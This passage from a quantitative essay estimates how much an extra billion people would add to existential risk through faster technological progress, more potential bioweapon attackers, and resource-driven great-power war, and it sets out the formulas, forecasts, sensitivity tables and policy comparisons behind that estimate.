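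In the simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the numbers were chosen to make the pattern easy to see, so these are not forecasts.

The result changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. If ten risky experiments each carry the same chance of disaster whether scientists run them in one year or over ten, speed does not change the total risk. But if running them together makes each one more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up, faster progress raises the total risk. For example, if doubling the speed of progress quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles even though the danger lasts half as long.

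| Source of the danger | Effect of faster progress on total risk |
|---|---|
| Technologies that already exist, with safer ones to come | Lowers it |
| Technologies that already exist, with no safer ones to come | None, because catastrophe is certain anyway |
| New technologies, each equally risky at any speed | None, unless people respond by spending more on safety |
| New technologies that are much riskier when developed quickly | Usually raises it, though a good safety policy can reverse this |
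| Dangerous technologies that speed up while protections do not | Can raise it, even to certainty |

In the newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer.

### How far to trust the model

The optimistic results depend heavily on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a policy failure could reverse them if it were severe and lasted long enough. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich their people are. This seems the most serious objection, because great-power rivalry also makes war an existential danger.

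The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version for making consumption rather than technology the main cause of danger, according to a *Summary* of his work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem, and in that model risk does rise with technology unless people act to reduce it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review written with Trammell's input, advised readers not to change their views much because of the 2020 paper.

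The newer model also takes the growth of technology as given, so it cannot show the effect of extra people by itself, but combining it with Jones's equation gives a rough estimate. The 2.3 per cent gain in income from another billion people equals about one year of progress in the simulation, and moving one year ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points.

The 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, is less reassuring. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in that model, a larger economy faces a greater risk each year if nothing else changes. Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if this effect is large and research quickly becomes less productive. More people could then raise the yearly risk faster than their discoveries reduced it.

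### More people who could do harm

A larger population also contains more people who might misuse a dangerous technology. If each person had a one in 800 billion chance each year of releasing an engineered disease that ends civilisation, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent with 8 billion people and a little over 1.1 per cent with 9 billion. As long as the yearly risk is small, it rises in proportion to population.

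Ord's account of information goods applies here too. A method for making a deadly virus is very easy to copy, so one person's discovery could help many attackers. A vaccine design is just as easy to copy, but people still have to manufacture the doses and deliver them in time. If another billion people raised the number of potential attackers by 12 per cent, then to keep the risk from rising, their discoveries would have to make each attacker about 11 per cent less likely to succeed.

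Very few people have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the skill to make a biological weapon. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but harmed nobody, because it had used a vaccine strain. Most of the next billion people will grow up in countries with few advanced laboratories, so they are less likely than average to become dangerous, but also less likely to discover a cure. Adjusting for poverty therefore lowers both the expected benefit and the expected harm of extra people. But if AI did most research and also gave anyone the skill to make a weapon, extra people would add fewer discoveries and more potential attackers.

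Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics over the next century includes weapons made by governments. If individuals and small groups accounted for all of that risk, 12 per cent more people would add about 0.4 percentage points, several times the 0.07 points they might remove through faster progress. The two effects would balance if individuals and small groups accounted for about a sixth of the risk. Nobody knows the true share. Governments have run the most capable biological weapons programmes so far, but one successful group would be enough to change that.

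## Estimating the strength of the whole pathway

The formula in the first section covered conflict of every kind. Narrowed to great-power war, it becomes:

added existential risk = *g* × *a* × *b* × *P* × *X*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *g* | Population growth as a proportion, 0.12 for one more billion people |
| *a* | Elasticity of resource pressure with respect to population |
| *b* | Elasticity of great-power war with respect to resource pressure |
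| *P* | Probability of a great-power war by 2100 without the extra people |
| *X* | Probability that such a war becomes an existential catastrophe |

The first three terms give the proportional rise in the chance of war. Multiplying by *P* converts this to percentage points, and *X* is the share of that rise that threatens humanity's future.

Simple multiplication works here because the changes are small. Strictly, population growth of 12 per cent multiplies the chance of war by 1.12 to the power of *a* × *b*. If *a* × *b* is 0.06, the exact rise is 0.68 per cent, and simple multiplication gives 0.72 per cent. If population doubled, the exact rise would be 4.2 per cent and simple multiplication would give 6 per cent, so the method is more accurate for one extra billion people than for several billion.

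### Two illustrative cases

Every input in this table is an assumption.

| | Cautious case | Alarmed case |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 1 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 1 |
| *P* | 30% | 50% |
| *X* | 1% | 10% |
| Added existential risk | 0.002 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| Roughly one chance in | 46,000 | 170 |

In the cautious case, another billion people raise resource pressure by 3.6 per cent. That raises the chance of war by 0.72 per cent, from 30 to about 30.2 per cent, and one in a hundred of those extra wars is existential. The results of the two cases differ by a factor of nearly 300, although no input differs by more than a factor of ten.

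### How likely a great-power war is

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century for the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years is about 80 per cent. But the chance of having no such war in the 80 years since 1945 would have been only 20 per cent, so the danger has probably fallen. Allowing for that, the article estimates a 45 per cent chance of a major great-power war by 2100. It puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and gives 10 to 50 per cent as a reasonable range.

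Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at 22 per cent (*Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*). The question requires more than 10 million deaths. If the chance of any great-power war by 2050 is one in three, about two-thirds of such wars would have to kill that many people. Under Clauset's power law, only 2.6 per cent of interstate wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths reach 10 million. The two forecasts are therefore consistent only if modern great-power wars are far more likely to escalate than past wars.

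Forecasters on another Metaculus question, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021), put the chance at 10 per cent.

Survey results can sound more alarming than they are. In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 per cent of the 447 strategists and foresight specialists surveyed expected another world war in the next ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 30 per cent, probably none would have said they expected it.

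The best single value for *P* is therefore about 45 per cent. Extending the low end of 80,000 Hours' range to 2100 at the same yearly rate gives 26 per cent, and the historical rate gives 80 per cent.

### How likely such a war is to be existential

80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe this century. The range is wide because it draws on two different methods. The first extrapolates from the sizes of past wars. In Braumoeller's model, any war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so 50 wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5 per cent. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, since leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before everyone was dead. The second method adds up guesses at the risk from each kind of weapon, which gives only 0.025 per cent. The final range also allows for wars that leave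 survivors but permanently damage their prospects.

Dividing that range by a 45 per cent chance of war puts *X* between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent. The middle value, taken as the geometric mean of the two ends, is 0.7 per cent.

Forecasts about nuclear weapons offer a rough check. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 8 per cent among specialists and 4 per cent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. If all of these disasters happened in great-power wars, between 9 and 18 per cent of such wars would cause one. If one in twenty of those disasters also proved permanent, *X* would be 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

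The alarmed case looks implausible by this measure. Even using the specialists' higher figure, more than half of these disasters would have to be permanent for *X* to reach 10 per cent through nuclear war. Biological weapons or hostile use of AI could make up some of the difference, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much.

### The two elasticities

Evidence from earlier sections puts *a* near 1 for land and water that nobody learns to use better, and near zero for metals over a century. For the world as a whole, 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but it is probably too high for the resources that great powers compete over, such as oil and rare earths.

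Nobody has measured *b* for great-power war, and the range of 0.25 to 0.5 estimated from droughts applies only to conflict within countries. An estimate has to start from the rivalries that scarcity could plausibly affect.

John Halstead faced the same problem in his report *Climate change and longtermism*. He found it difficult to see how warming could be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thought it could matter more between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but that other causes mattered much more there too. The survey by Aylward and colleagues supports this view. Of the respondents who expected a world war, 43 per cent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the nearby seas, and 25 per cent in Eastern Europe.

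In the newer survey by Williams and colleagues, the 110 nuclear experts divided the risk of a nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly among five rivalries, including India and Pakistan. Suppose that the rivalry between India and Pakistan accounts for a fifth of the risk and has an elasticity of 0.25, and that scarcity doesn't affect the other four. Then *b* is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05.

Many strategists would choose a higher number. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 64 per cent of respondents expected a war at least partly over fresh water within ten years. Such a war would be a sharp break with the twentieth century, and it would not necessarily involve a great power.

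With these values, one more billion people add

0.12 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.45 × 0.007 ≈ 0.000006

to existential risk by 2100. That is 0.0006 percentage points, or about one chance in 175,000. Even this slightly overstates the effect, because the extra billion will arrive over a decade or more and the formula treats them as present from the start.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values just given. The high value for *b* assumes that great-power war responds to scarcity as strongly as civil conflict does to a sudden shortage.

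| Input | Low value | Added risk (percentage points) | High value | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0019 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0057 |
| *P* | 26% | 0.0003 | 80% | 0.0010 |
| *X* | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 4.4% | 0.0036 |

The result depends most on *b*, which has the least evidence behind it, then on *X*. It depends least on the chance of war, which the most forecasters have estimated. In the two illustrative cases, *X* mattered most because it varied tenfold and *b* only fivefold. Setting all four inputs to their high values gives 0.2 percentage points, about a third of the alarmed case.

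*a* can be positive even when resource pressure is falling. Suppose better technology would cut pressure by 20 per cent in any case, and another billion people push it up by 3.6 per cent. Pressure still falls by 17 per cent, but it would have fallen by 20 per cent without the extra people. Technology lowers *a* only if the extra people cause the improvement, as Boserup's villagers did.

If they cause enough of it, *a* is negative. If *a* were −0.1, another billion people would reduce existential risk by 0.0002 percentage points. A negative *a* seems possible for energy or metals over a century, but unlikely for water in the Sahel over the next thirty years.

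### Tension without war

The formula counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly, but rivalry can also prevent cooperation without any fighting. 80,000 Hours notes that China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan. That same year, Russian diplomats reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons.

Ord's figure for great-power war, about one in 60, includes damage of this kind. Subtracting the direct risk of 0.3 per cent leaves about 1.4 per cent for the indirect route. Adding a term for it gives

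added risk = *g* × *a* × (*b* × *P* × *X* + *t* × *I*)

where *t* is the elasticity of this indirect danger with respect to resource pressure and *I* is its size, 1.4 per cent. If *t* is 0.05, the same as *b*, the total rises fivefold to 0.003 percentage points. But governments quarrel over water and minerals much more often than they fight over them, so *t* could well be higher. At 0.2, the total is about 0.011 points.

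This is the original formula's most important omission. Even so, the disputes that disrupted cooperation in 2022 were about Taiwan and Ukraine, and population growth had little to do with either.

### Thresholds and very large wars

A shortage may do little harm until several grain exporters ban sales at once. We can allow for this by adding *q* × *P* × *X*, where *q* is the chance that the extra billion people push the world over a threshold that doubles the risk of war. A doubling would be a severe shock. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

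If *q* is 1 per cent, the new term adds 0.003 percentage points, several times the original estimate. However, extra people may only make the world cross a threshold sooner. If the world would have crossed it ten years later anyway, the extra people add ten years of danger instead of the whole period to 2100, and the term shrinks to about 0.0004 percentage points.

Very large wars can also make averages misleading, which is a reason to take the high values of *X* seriously. Adding another term for these wars would count them twice, because *X* already measures the chance of an extreme outcome.

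### Multiplying best guesses

Multiplying middle values can badly understate the average risk. Suppose each of three inputs is equally likely to take a low or a high value:

| Input | Low or high value | Middle value used so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.005 or 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *X* | 0.1% or 4.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Using the averages raises the estimate from 0.0006 to 0.015 percentage points. It rises further if high values tend to occur together, reaching 0.05 points in the extreme case where all three are high or all three are low. Some correlation is plausible, because a world that copes badly with shortages might also be bad at preventing escalation.

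An even chance that *b* is as high as 0.5 is too high, though, because historians have found so little sign of resource wars. If the chance is one in ten, and high values don't tend to occur together, the estimate is about 0.003 points.

Doubt about whether a link exists lowers the estimate less than one might expect. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that *b* is exactly zero should only halve it.

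| Version | Added risk (percentage points) | Roughly one chance in |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values, direct route only | 0.0006 | 175,000 |
| With the indirect route, *t* = 0.05 | 0.003 | 32,000 |
| With the indirect route, *t* = 0.2 | 0.011 | 9,400 |
| With a 1% chance of crossing a threshold | 0.004 | 27,000 |
| Averages in place of middle values | 0.015 | 6,600 |
| The same, with high values always together | 0.05 | 1,900 |

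A reasonable estimate for the whole pathway is about 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The true value could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Comparison with other estimates

An increase of 0.01 percentage points is about 1/1,700 of the total existential risk that Ord estimated for 80,000 Hours. It is also smaller than either effect in the previous section, where faster progress might remove 0.07 points and more potential attackers might add 0.4 points.

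The closest published comparison is with climate change, which could also damage harvests, start civil wars and so draw larger states into conflict. In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead's best guess for its indirect contribution to existential risk is on the order of one in 100,000, and he struggles to get the figure above one in 1,000. A discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Climate change problem profile* quotes the organisation's guess of about one in 1,000. The estimate for an extra billion people lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

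Halstead's lower figure is a reason to think one in 10,000 is too high. In the economic models he prefers, 4°C of warming would do damage equal to about 5 per cent of world output. On Kuruc's figures, sharing natural resources with another billion people would cost the average person about 0.6 per cent of income. If warming does about eight times as much economic harm as that, it should probably also do more to cause wars.

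### Reducing the danger directly

Williams and colleagues also asked how much particular policies would reduce the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The two that respondents favoured were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or by mistake and plans how to prevent this.

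| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction from the communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction from six policies together | 50% | 42% |
| Chance that governments create the network | 15% | 10% |
| The same chance after $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |

By the experts' estimates, spending $500 million raises the chance of having the network by 10 percentage points, and the network cuts the risk by a quarter, so the expected reduction in risk is 2.5 per cent. By the superforecasters' estimates, it is 1.2 per cent. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.05, another billion people would raise the chance of a great-power war by only 0.18 per cent. If *b* is 0.5 instead, the two effects are similar in size.

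These are opinions about policies that no group of governments has tried in full, and few of the respondents came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. But the opinions would have to be very wrong for slower population growth to be the better way to prevent war, because spending $500 million could not come close to reducing the world's population by a billion.

Even preventing war may be an inefficient way to reduce existential risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific danger, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Halstead similarly prefers working on relations between the major powers to preventing war by limiting climate change. Population growth is at least as far removed from existential catastrophe as climate change is.

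Governments can also reduce resource pressure without changing population size. About a seventh of the gain from the farming reforms that Gerten and colleagues studied would be enough to support another billion people. Better irrigation and less waste could begin to help within a few harvests, much sooner than lower birth rates could.
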